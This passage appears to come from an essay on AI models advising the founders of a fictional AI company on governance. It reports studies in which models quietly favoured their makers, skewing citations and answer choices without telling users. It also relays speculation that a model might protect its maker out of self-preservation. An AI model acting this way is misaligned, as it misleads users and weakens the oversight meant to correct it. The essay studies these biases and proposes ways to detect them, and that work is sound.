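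In another test, a user with an offer of a better-paid but duller job asked only for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited one paper, which usually supports taking such an offer, in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A user who saw only one answer could not notice this difference.

Betley and colleagues also asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question. All four came from the same model, but the file credited them to different models. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose the answer labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labeled GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in 26%. OpenAI's agent favored the GPT-4o label on a different set of questions but not on the proofs. Neither agent told the user that the labels had affected its choices. The bias disappeared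 when the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers. The researchers warn against using the results to rank companies because they developed most of their tests on Claude models.

A small bias would do little harm in some decisions. In the two-futures example, Marlstone should choose strict limits on investors if dominance is more than 40% likely. If the true probability is 42% and the adviser puts it at 38%, the founders will choose ordinary shares, but the mistake lowers their expected score by only 0.2 points out of 10. If the true probability is 70%, an estimate of 38% lowers their expected score by 3 points, but other forecasters would probably notice an error that large. The greater danger is that an adviser could also be slightly biased in which structures it mentions, which research it cites and how it scores each future, and these biases could all favor the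 same structure.

Asking the same model again wouldn't help much because, as Finke and Casper point out, every copy of a model has the same biases, while different people have different ones. Marlstone could also ask its competitors' models, which should expose a bias toward Marlstone but wouldn't expose one that all AI companies share, such as a preference for weak outside oversight.

The two researchers also consider why a model might defend its maker. The company may have intended it, or it may be a side effect of training, for example on text that employees wrote. The model may also have developed the goal on its own because protecting its maker helps it preserve itself. Their experiment can't show which explanation is correct. The last would be the most worrying in an oracle, because the model would be advising Marlstone's founders on how much power to give the safety panel, which can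 block that model's release.

### Options, recommendations and decisions

How much these problems matter depends on what the founders use the system for. If it only supplies options, they don't have to trust it much, because they can check each loophole and judge each design themselves. The main risk is that it leaves out options its maker would dislike. Using several companies' models reduces this risk, since a good option only has to appear on one model's list. If three models each miss a good option 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time.

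The founders could also test this use before relying on it. Lawyers could hide 20 loopholes in a charter, ten that help the model's maker and ten that hurt it, and count how many of each the model reports. A model that found nearly all of both kinds would be worth using right away.

A recommendation requires more trust, because it depends on forecasts and values that the founders can't check in the same way. They should at least ask how much weight the model gave to each group's interests. If it recommends a trust because it counts the public's interests twice as much as shareholders', they can decide whether they agree. They could then give it the same facts under the names of its maker, a competitor and an invented company, and see whether it recommends the same structure each time. Betley and colleagues used this method for investments and jobs. It would suit governance just as well, although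 a model might recognize Anthropic's trust under any name.

A forecasting record would also help in assessing the model's judgment. The model could predict whether trustees will fill a vacancy within 60 days, or whether a safety committee will delay the next release. Fifty such predictions would provide more evidence in one year than a single charter would in ten years, though they might provide little evidence about its judgment of extreme events.

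If the system decides, it matters who controls it. Marlstone's engineers train the model, write its instructions and choose which version to run. If the trustees had to follow its choice of directors, Petra could change the board by changing the model. The founders could deny her control of the model, but somebody would need the power to replace it if it went wrong, and that person would have the final say. Delaware law requires directors to be human, but it can't stop them from doing whatever a model recommends.

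Even a perfect test record wouldn't solve this. It would be evidence of knowledge, which by Estlund's argument doesn't give anyone the right to rule, and people with different values would still disagree about what the system should aim for. A small, reversible power would be easier to defend. Marlstone could let an AI monitor delay a release by two weeks when safety tests are missing, and let the panel cancel the delay. If 19 out of 20 delays were unnecessary, the company would have lost 38 weeks over several years to stop one bad release, and the founders could decide whether that was worth it.
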